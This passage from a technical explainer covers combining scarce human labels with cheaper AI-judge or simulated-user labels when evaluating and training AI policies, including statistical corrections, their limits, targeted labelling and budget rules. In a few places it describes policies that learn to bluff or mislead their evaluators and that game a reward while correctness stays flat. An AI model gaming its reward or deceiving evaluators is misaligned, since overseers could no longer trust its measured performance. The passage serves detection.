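| The same, if they choose it 55% of the time | 780 comparisons |
| The new policy is at most 5 points below an even split, if the two are equal | 620 comparisons |
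| The same, at most 3 points below | 1,700 comparisons |
| Task success rises from 64% to 78% | 160 conversations with each version |
| Task success rises from 64% to 69% | 1,400 conversations with each version |
| People accept 48% of wrong answers, up from 30% | 110 wrong answers from each policy |

A test needs more comparisons when each person gives several answers. Showing that two policies are about equal also takes more data than many experimenters expect, because a small test that finds no difference may have missed one.

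*Mind the Sim2Real Gap* recommends comparing agents broadly in simulation, then giving people a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, from every domain, rather than repeating every task. Researchers should report whether the ranking and main conclusions stayed the same. When a test includes answers known to be wrong, they should record approval and correctness separately. Wen and colleagues did this and found policies that a preference test alone would have rewarded.

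### Signs during training that judge and people are parting

The most direct check is to measure the judge's agreement with people again on the newest outputs. In the example with bluffs, agreement fell from 95% to 65% while the policy was still slightly better than at the start, so developers could have noticed the problem before the policy became worse than when it started. About 135 comparisons at each of two checkpoints are enough to detect a fall from 80% to 65%. If developers use these comparisons to decide when to stop, they need new ones for the final test, because the chosen version will partly fit the first set.

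Checking with a second simulated judge or user costs less than checking with people. If a policy keeps improving with the simulator it trains against but not with a second one, it has probably adapted to the quirks of the first. Suh and colleagues found that assistants trained with role-playing users did badly when paired with other simulators. Agreement between two language models is less reassuring, since both may miss the same convincing mistakes.

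Developers should also watch for unintended changes in outputs. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries grew from 132 to about 164 characters on average and often ended in stray punctuation, which the researchers removed before showing them to people. Developers working with simulated users can usefully compare the users' message length, politeness and number of questions with records of real conversations. On tasks with known answers, a reward that rises while correctness stays flat is the clearest sign of trouble, and developers can check for it without human judges.

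## Combining a few human labels with many simulated ones

A developer checking a policy usually has a small human test and a much larger simulated one. The human result is imprecise, and the simulated result may be biased. A simple correction combines the two results into one estimate that still treats people's answers as the standard but needs fewer of them. Related methods train on both human and simulated labels.

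### Correcting a simulated win rate

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the correction for any study that supplements real measurements with a model's predictions. Boyeau, Angelopoulos and Jordan (2024), in *AutoEval Done Right*, applied it to the evaluation of AI models. People label a random sample of pairs. The judge labels the same sample, plus a much larger set of pairs from the same source. The estimate is the judge's average on the large set plus the average difference between people and the judge on the shared sample:

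$$\text{corrected rate} = \bar J_{\text{large}} + \left(\bar H_{\text{shared}} - \bar J_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the human's answer and $J$ is the simulated judge's, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. On average, the judge's bias is the same in both $J$ terms, so it cancels, whatever its cause.

Suppose a simulated judge prefers a new policy on 60% of 10,000 pairs. On 500 other pairs, people prefer it 55% of the time and the judge 61%, and they agree on 80% of the pairs. The judge's rate is 6 points too high on those 500 pairs, so the corrected rate is 60 − 6 = 54%.

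The 500 human labels also become slightly more informative. People and the judge disagree on 100 of the 500 pairs, and the difference between their answers has a variance of $0.20 - 0.06^2 = 0.196$. People's answers alone have a variance of $0.55 \times 0.45 = 0.2475$. The corrected rate therefore has a variance of

$$\frac{0.196}{500} + \frac{0.24}{10{,}000} \approx 0.000417$$

People alone would need $0.2475/0.000417$, or about 590 labels, to be as precise.

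The plain correction gives the simulated answers too much influence when the judge is mediocre, and with a poor judge the result can be less precise than people's answers alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by giving the simulated part a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{corrected rate} = \bar H_{\text{shared}} + \lambda\left(\bar J_{\text{large}} - \bar J_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

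A weight of 1 gives the original correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. The best weight is the covariance of the human and simulated answers, divided by the variance of the simulated ones and by $1 + n/N$, where $n$ is the number of shared pairs and $N$ the number of further pairs. In the example it is about 0.58:

| Estimate | Win rate | Margin of error | Equivalent number of human labels |
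|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 points | – |
| People alone | 55% | ±4.4 points | 500 |
| Corrected, weight 1 | 54% | ±4.0 points | 590 |
| Corrected, weight 0.58 | 54.4% | ±3.5 points | 750 |

The margin of error from the judge alone is the narrowest, but it covers only random error. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested such margins by repeatedly drawing small samples from translation data that people had scored in full. The 95% ranges from a prompted judge alone contained the true difference between two systems only about 30% of the time. The corrected ranges contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from people alone.

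The correction needs a random sample of human-labeled outputs from the same source as the large set. If people label only early outputs, the correction measures the judge's bias only on those. The sample also has to be large enough to estimate the weight and the margin of error. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found in simulations that the usual significance test can give too many false positives when there are few human labels. For small samples, they recommend a permutation test, which is more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference. The correction can't fix errors in people's answers. If a policy has learned to mislead its evaluators, the correction estimates how often they approve of its answers, not how often those answers are correct.

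### Why high agreement saves few labels

With unlimited simulated labels, the share of human labels that the weighted correction saves equals the squared correlation $\rho^2$ between human and simulated answers. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.60 and $\rho^2$ is 0.35, so 65 human labels do the work of 100. If each side wins about half the time and the judge errs equally in both directions, the correlation is twice the agreement rate minus 1:

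| Agreement with people | Human labels saved, at most | 500 human labels are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 550 |
| 70% | 16% | 600 |
| 80% | 36% | 780 |
| 85% | 49% | 980 |
| 90% | 64% | 1,390 |

When one side wins most of the time, agreement is an even poorer guide to how much simulated labels reduce the number of human labels needed, because much of the agreement is due to chance. If all of it is due to chance, then however high the agreement is, the correlation between human and simulated labels is zero and the simulated labels don't reduce the number of human labels needed.

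Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, measured how many human labels simulated ones could save, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. They averaged the results over pairs of models with at least 100 votes. Using GPT-4's judgments reduced the number of human labels needed by 12% on both datasets. For three ready-made reward models, the reduction ranged from 8% to 12% on Chatbot Arena and from 6% to 10% on MT-Bench.

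Fine-tuning a reward model with 8 billion parameters on existing votes raised its saving in human labels on Chatbot Arena from 8% to 25%. Each test used a model whose answers were left out of the fine-tuning, so the gain applies to new models too. In repeated samples of the votes, the actual saving matched the saving predicted from the correlation.

These judges are old, but newer ones may not save many more human labels on matters of taste, since Norman and colleagues found that newer judges agree with people's preferences only slightly better than older ones do.

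### The factor-of-two limit

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on such corrections when the evaluated model is at least as good as the judge. The theorem applies when the trusted standard and the judge both rate each output as a success or a failure, and the items with trusted labels are a random sample. The judge must agree with the standard at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. Under these conditions, no unbiased method can make the trusted labels worth more than twice their number, however many simulated labels it uses.

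Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method of this kind is more precise than the weighted correction, so each trusted label is worth at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$ labels. They then prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half.

The second part can be understood by counting failures. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 1,000 questions. A judge that approved every answer would be wrong 100 times, and the theorem assumes that the real judge is wrong at least that often. Compared with approving everything, each failure the judge catches removes one error, and each good answer it rejects adds one. It must therefore reject at least as many good answers as bad ones, so a rejected answer is a real failure at most half the time. For two yes-or-no variables,

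$$\rho^2 = \big[P(\text{fail}\mid\text{rejected}) - P(\text{fail}\mid\text{approved})\big] \times \big[P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{fail}) - P(\text{rejected}\mid\text{success})\big]$$

The first bracket is at most one half and the second at most 1. (If the judge's verdicts tend to be the opposite of the truth, the same argument works with the verdicts reversed.)

The limit is a best case. If the judge catches 60 of the 100 failures and rejects 80 good answers, it agrees with the standard 88% of the time. But its squared correlation with the standard, $\rho^2$, is only 0.20, so each trusted label combined with the judge's labels is worth at most 1.24 trusted labels used alone.

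A stronger judge can exceed this limit. If it makes a fraction $\epsilon$ of the evaluated model's mistakes, the limit rises to $2/\epsilon$, or 4 for half as many mistakes and 20 for a tenth as many. A judge can have this advantage when it is a flagship model evaluating a much weaker one, or when checking an answer is far easier than producing it. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts also helps, although Dorner and colleagues prove a similar factor-of-two limit for the weighted correction in that case.

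In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor for yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when leading 2024 models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged answers on MT-Bench, the factor came close to two for some models but never reached it.

In a preference test, the "success rate" is the policy's win rate. The theorem doesn't cover the worked example, because the judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and the policy wins only 55%. The correlation still limits the saving. If the policy won half the time, the judge would need to agree with people on more than about 85% of pairs to double the value of the human labels. In most of the preference studies, people agree with one another less often than that.

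Without a correction, a weak judge can reverse a ranking. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. They differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, so every additional correct answer counts as a mistake, and the best model receives the lowest score. The correction removes this bias, but each trusted label is worth at most 1.125 trusted labels used without the judge.

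### Choosing which pairs people see

If pairs are chosen at random, people label many that the judge gets right anyway. An experimenter can send doubtful pairs to people more often, provided every pair has a known chance of selection and the estimate adjusts for it. If doubtful pairs have a 20% chance and easy ones a 2% chance, each human-labeled easy pair has to count ten times as much in the correction as each human-labeled doubtful pair.

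Choosing which pairs people label usually improves measurement only modestly. Suppose the judge agrees with people on 95% of one half of the pairs and 65% of the other half, with errors in both directions. The best plan puts about 73% of the human labels on the harder half, and 500 labels then correct the judge as precisely as about 600 labels on randomly chosen pairs. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) finds that the benefit depends on how large the judge's errors are, how much the trusted ratings vary and how unevenly the errors are spread. If the judge is equally unreliable on all pairs, choosing which ones people label doesn't help.

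In training, directing human effort to the judge's mistakes can help much more. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o label every pair, trained a reward model on those labels, and ranked the pairs by how strongly the reward model supported their labels. Strongly supported labels were usually right. The program reversed labels that the reward model strongly contradicted, and people labelled the next most doubtful pairs. The program then trained a new reward model, leaving out many of the remaining doubtful pairs and repeating the human labels several times to give them more influence.

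After several rounds, people had labelled 6% of the dialogue pairs in HH-RLHF and 7% of the Reddit summaries. The final reward model relabelled each whole dataset, and the researchers trained policies on the result. The table shows how often each policy beat a model trained only by imitation:

| Source of the training labels | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
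| GPT-4o, with people labelling 6–7% chosen as above | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the targeted method beat full human labelling because it filtered out noisy labels. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the policies, so we don't know whether people would prefer them. The dialogue reward model also matched 92% of the test labels. It couldn't have done so if 39% of those labels were random errors, which is one estimate for HH-RLHF, so either that estimate is too high or the test used cleaner labels. With noisier human answers, the gain might be smaller.

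Five rounds of adding the chosen human labels alone raised the reward model's accuracy on dialogue only from 75.0% to 75.8%. Accuracy reached 87.7% when human labels were also given extra influence and doubtful pairs were removed. A few hundred corrections have little effect if thousands of similar mistakes remain in the training set.

Liu and colleagues also focused on mistakes when they built Skywork-Reward-V2. In each round, they looked for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

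### Correcting the training loss

A program can correct the total training loss in the same way as a win rate, instead of replacing individual labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation. The program computes the loss on all the simulated labels. On pairs that also have human labels, it computes the loss with each kind of label and adds the difference. If the human-labelled pairs came from a different model, it gives more weight to those that the current model is likely to produce.

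In their bound, the part of the error that depends on human labels is proportional to $\sqrt{\nu/n}$, where $\nu$ is the share of pairs on which people and the judge disagree and $n$ is the number of human labels. Halving the disagreement rate therefore halves the number of human labels needed to keep that part of the error the same.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by flipping 40% of the labels at random and restoring the accurate label for a fifth of the pairs. The corrected policy beat the starting policy 93% of the time, compared with 84% for ordinary training on the mixed labels and 96% when all the labels were accurate. But the accurate labels came from GPT-4o-mini rather than people, and because the flips were random, the experiment didn't test the method on the systematic bias it is designed to remove.

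The comparison also leaves out a policy trained only on the accurate fifth of the labels. When 40% of the noisy labels are flipped, each carries about one twenty-fifth as much information as an accurate one, so four noisy labels for every accurate one would add only about 16% more information. Much of the improvement may come from giving the noisy labels less influence.

### Fresh human labels during training

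A correction based on early outputs may fail once the policy changes. In the earlier bluffing example, only about 10 of 500 random pairs can reveal the judge's mistake at the start, compared with about 100 at the checkpoint where 12% of answers are bluffs.

Developers should therefore save some human labels for later checkpoints. Xu and colleagues found that spreading human labels over several rounds raised reward-model accuracy by up to 4.2 points compared with collecting them all at once. Smaller batches brought no clear further benefit, so the researchers recommend about two rounds. However, their pairs were fixed in advance, and a policy that generates new answers may need more frequent checks.

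Labels on doubtful pairs can't also serve as a simple random sample for the final measurement, because they would make the judge look worse than it is.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Let $n$ be the number of human labels and $M$ the total number of pairs the judge labels, including the shared ones. With the best weight, the variance of the corrected win rate is proportional to

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{n} + \frac{\rho^2}{M}$$

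If a human label costs $c_H$ and a simulated one $c_J$, the variance for a given budget is smallest when

$$\frac{n}{M} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{\rho^2} \times \frac{c_J}{c_H}}$$

With the judge from the worked example ($\rho^2 = 0.35$) and the prices in *AlpacaFarm* (30 cents for a human label and 1.2 cents for a simulated one), the best ratio is about 27 human labels per 100 simulated ones. A budget of 150 dollars then buys about 436 human and 1,600 simulated labels, which together are worth about 585 human labels. Spending it all on human labels would buy 500.

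*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and a simple way to check an existing plan. The share of the budget spent on human labels should equal the share of the variance that comes from calibrating the judge. In one of its experiments, where 50 of 1,000 prompts (5%) had human labels, calibration caused about 90% of the variance. The best share of prompts to label would have been about 17%.

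The next table applies the formula to judges of different quality. Its last two columns assume that a simulated label costs a hundredth of a human one:

| $\rho^2$ | The judge pays off if its labels cost less than | Human labels per 100 simulated | Money saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1/38 of a human label | 30 | 4% |
| 0.25 | 1/14 | 17 | 16% |
| 0.35 | 1/9 | 14 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 1/6 | 10 | 40% |
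| 0.80 | 1/2.6 | 5 | 71% |

A pilot in which people and the judge label the same random pairs gives an estimate of $\rho^2$, but the estimate is imprecise if the pilot is small. With 100 pairs and 80% agreement, $\rho^2$ could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6. The pilot labels can still count towards the final estimate if the judge stays the same.

Choosing between judges or prompts also uses human labels. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) divides the human labels between finding candidate judges, calibrating them and choosing the best one. The final choice needs more labels when there are more candidates, because a poor judge can score best by chance. With a few hundred labels, it is sensible to compare two or three judges rather than twenty, and to keep a separate sample for measuring the policy.

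If a judge marks single answers as correct or incorrect, the calibration labels can also be divided between correct and incorrect answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a rule for this split when the judge is rarely wrong. If the judge approves 80% of answers and is equally accurate on both kinds, the rule gives about four correct answers for each incorrect one.

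### When to use people only

Human labels alone are the better choice when the judge costs more than it saves. At the *AlpacaFarm* prices, a simulated label cost 1/25 as much as a human one. GPT-4's 12% saving on Chatbot Arena would justify paying at most about 1/31 as much, so the whole budget should have gone to human labels. At the higher human prices and lower AI prices that Lambert gives, the same judge would save a little money.

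Using only human labels is also better when the budget allows just a few dozen of them, because that is too few to reliably estimate the judge's bias or how much weight to give its labels. It is also better for results about a small group, because a correction calculated from everyone's answers can be wrong for that group. If the group's own human sample is large enough to measure the judge's bias well, the judge's labels may add little.

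In less clear cases, an experimenter can adjust how much to rely on the judge as human labels arrive. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) describes a method that does this and returns to human data alone if the judge is not accurate enough. When the evaluated model may be better than its judge, the safest choice is to plan for the full number of human labels and treat any gain from the judge as extra precision.
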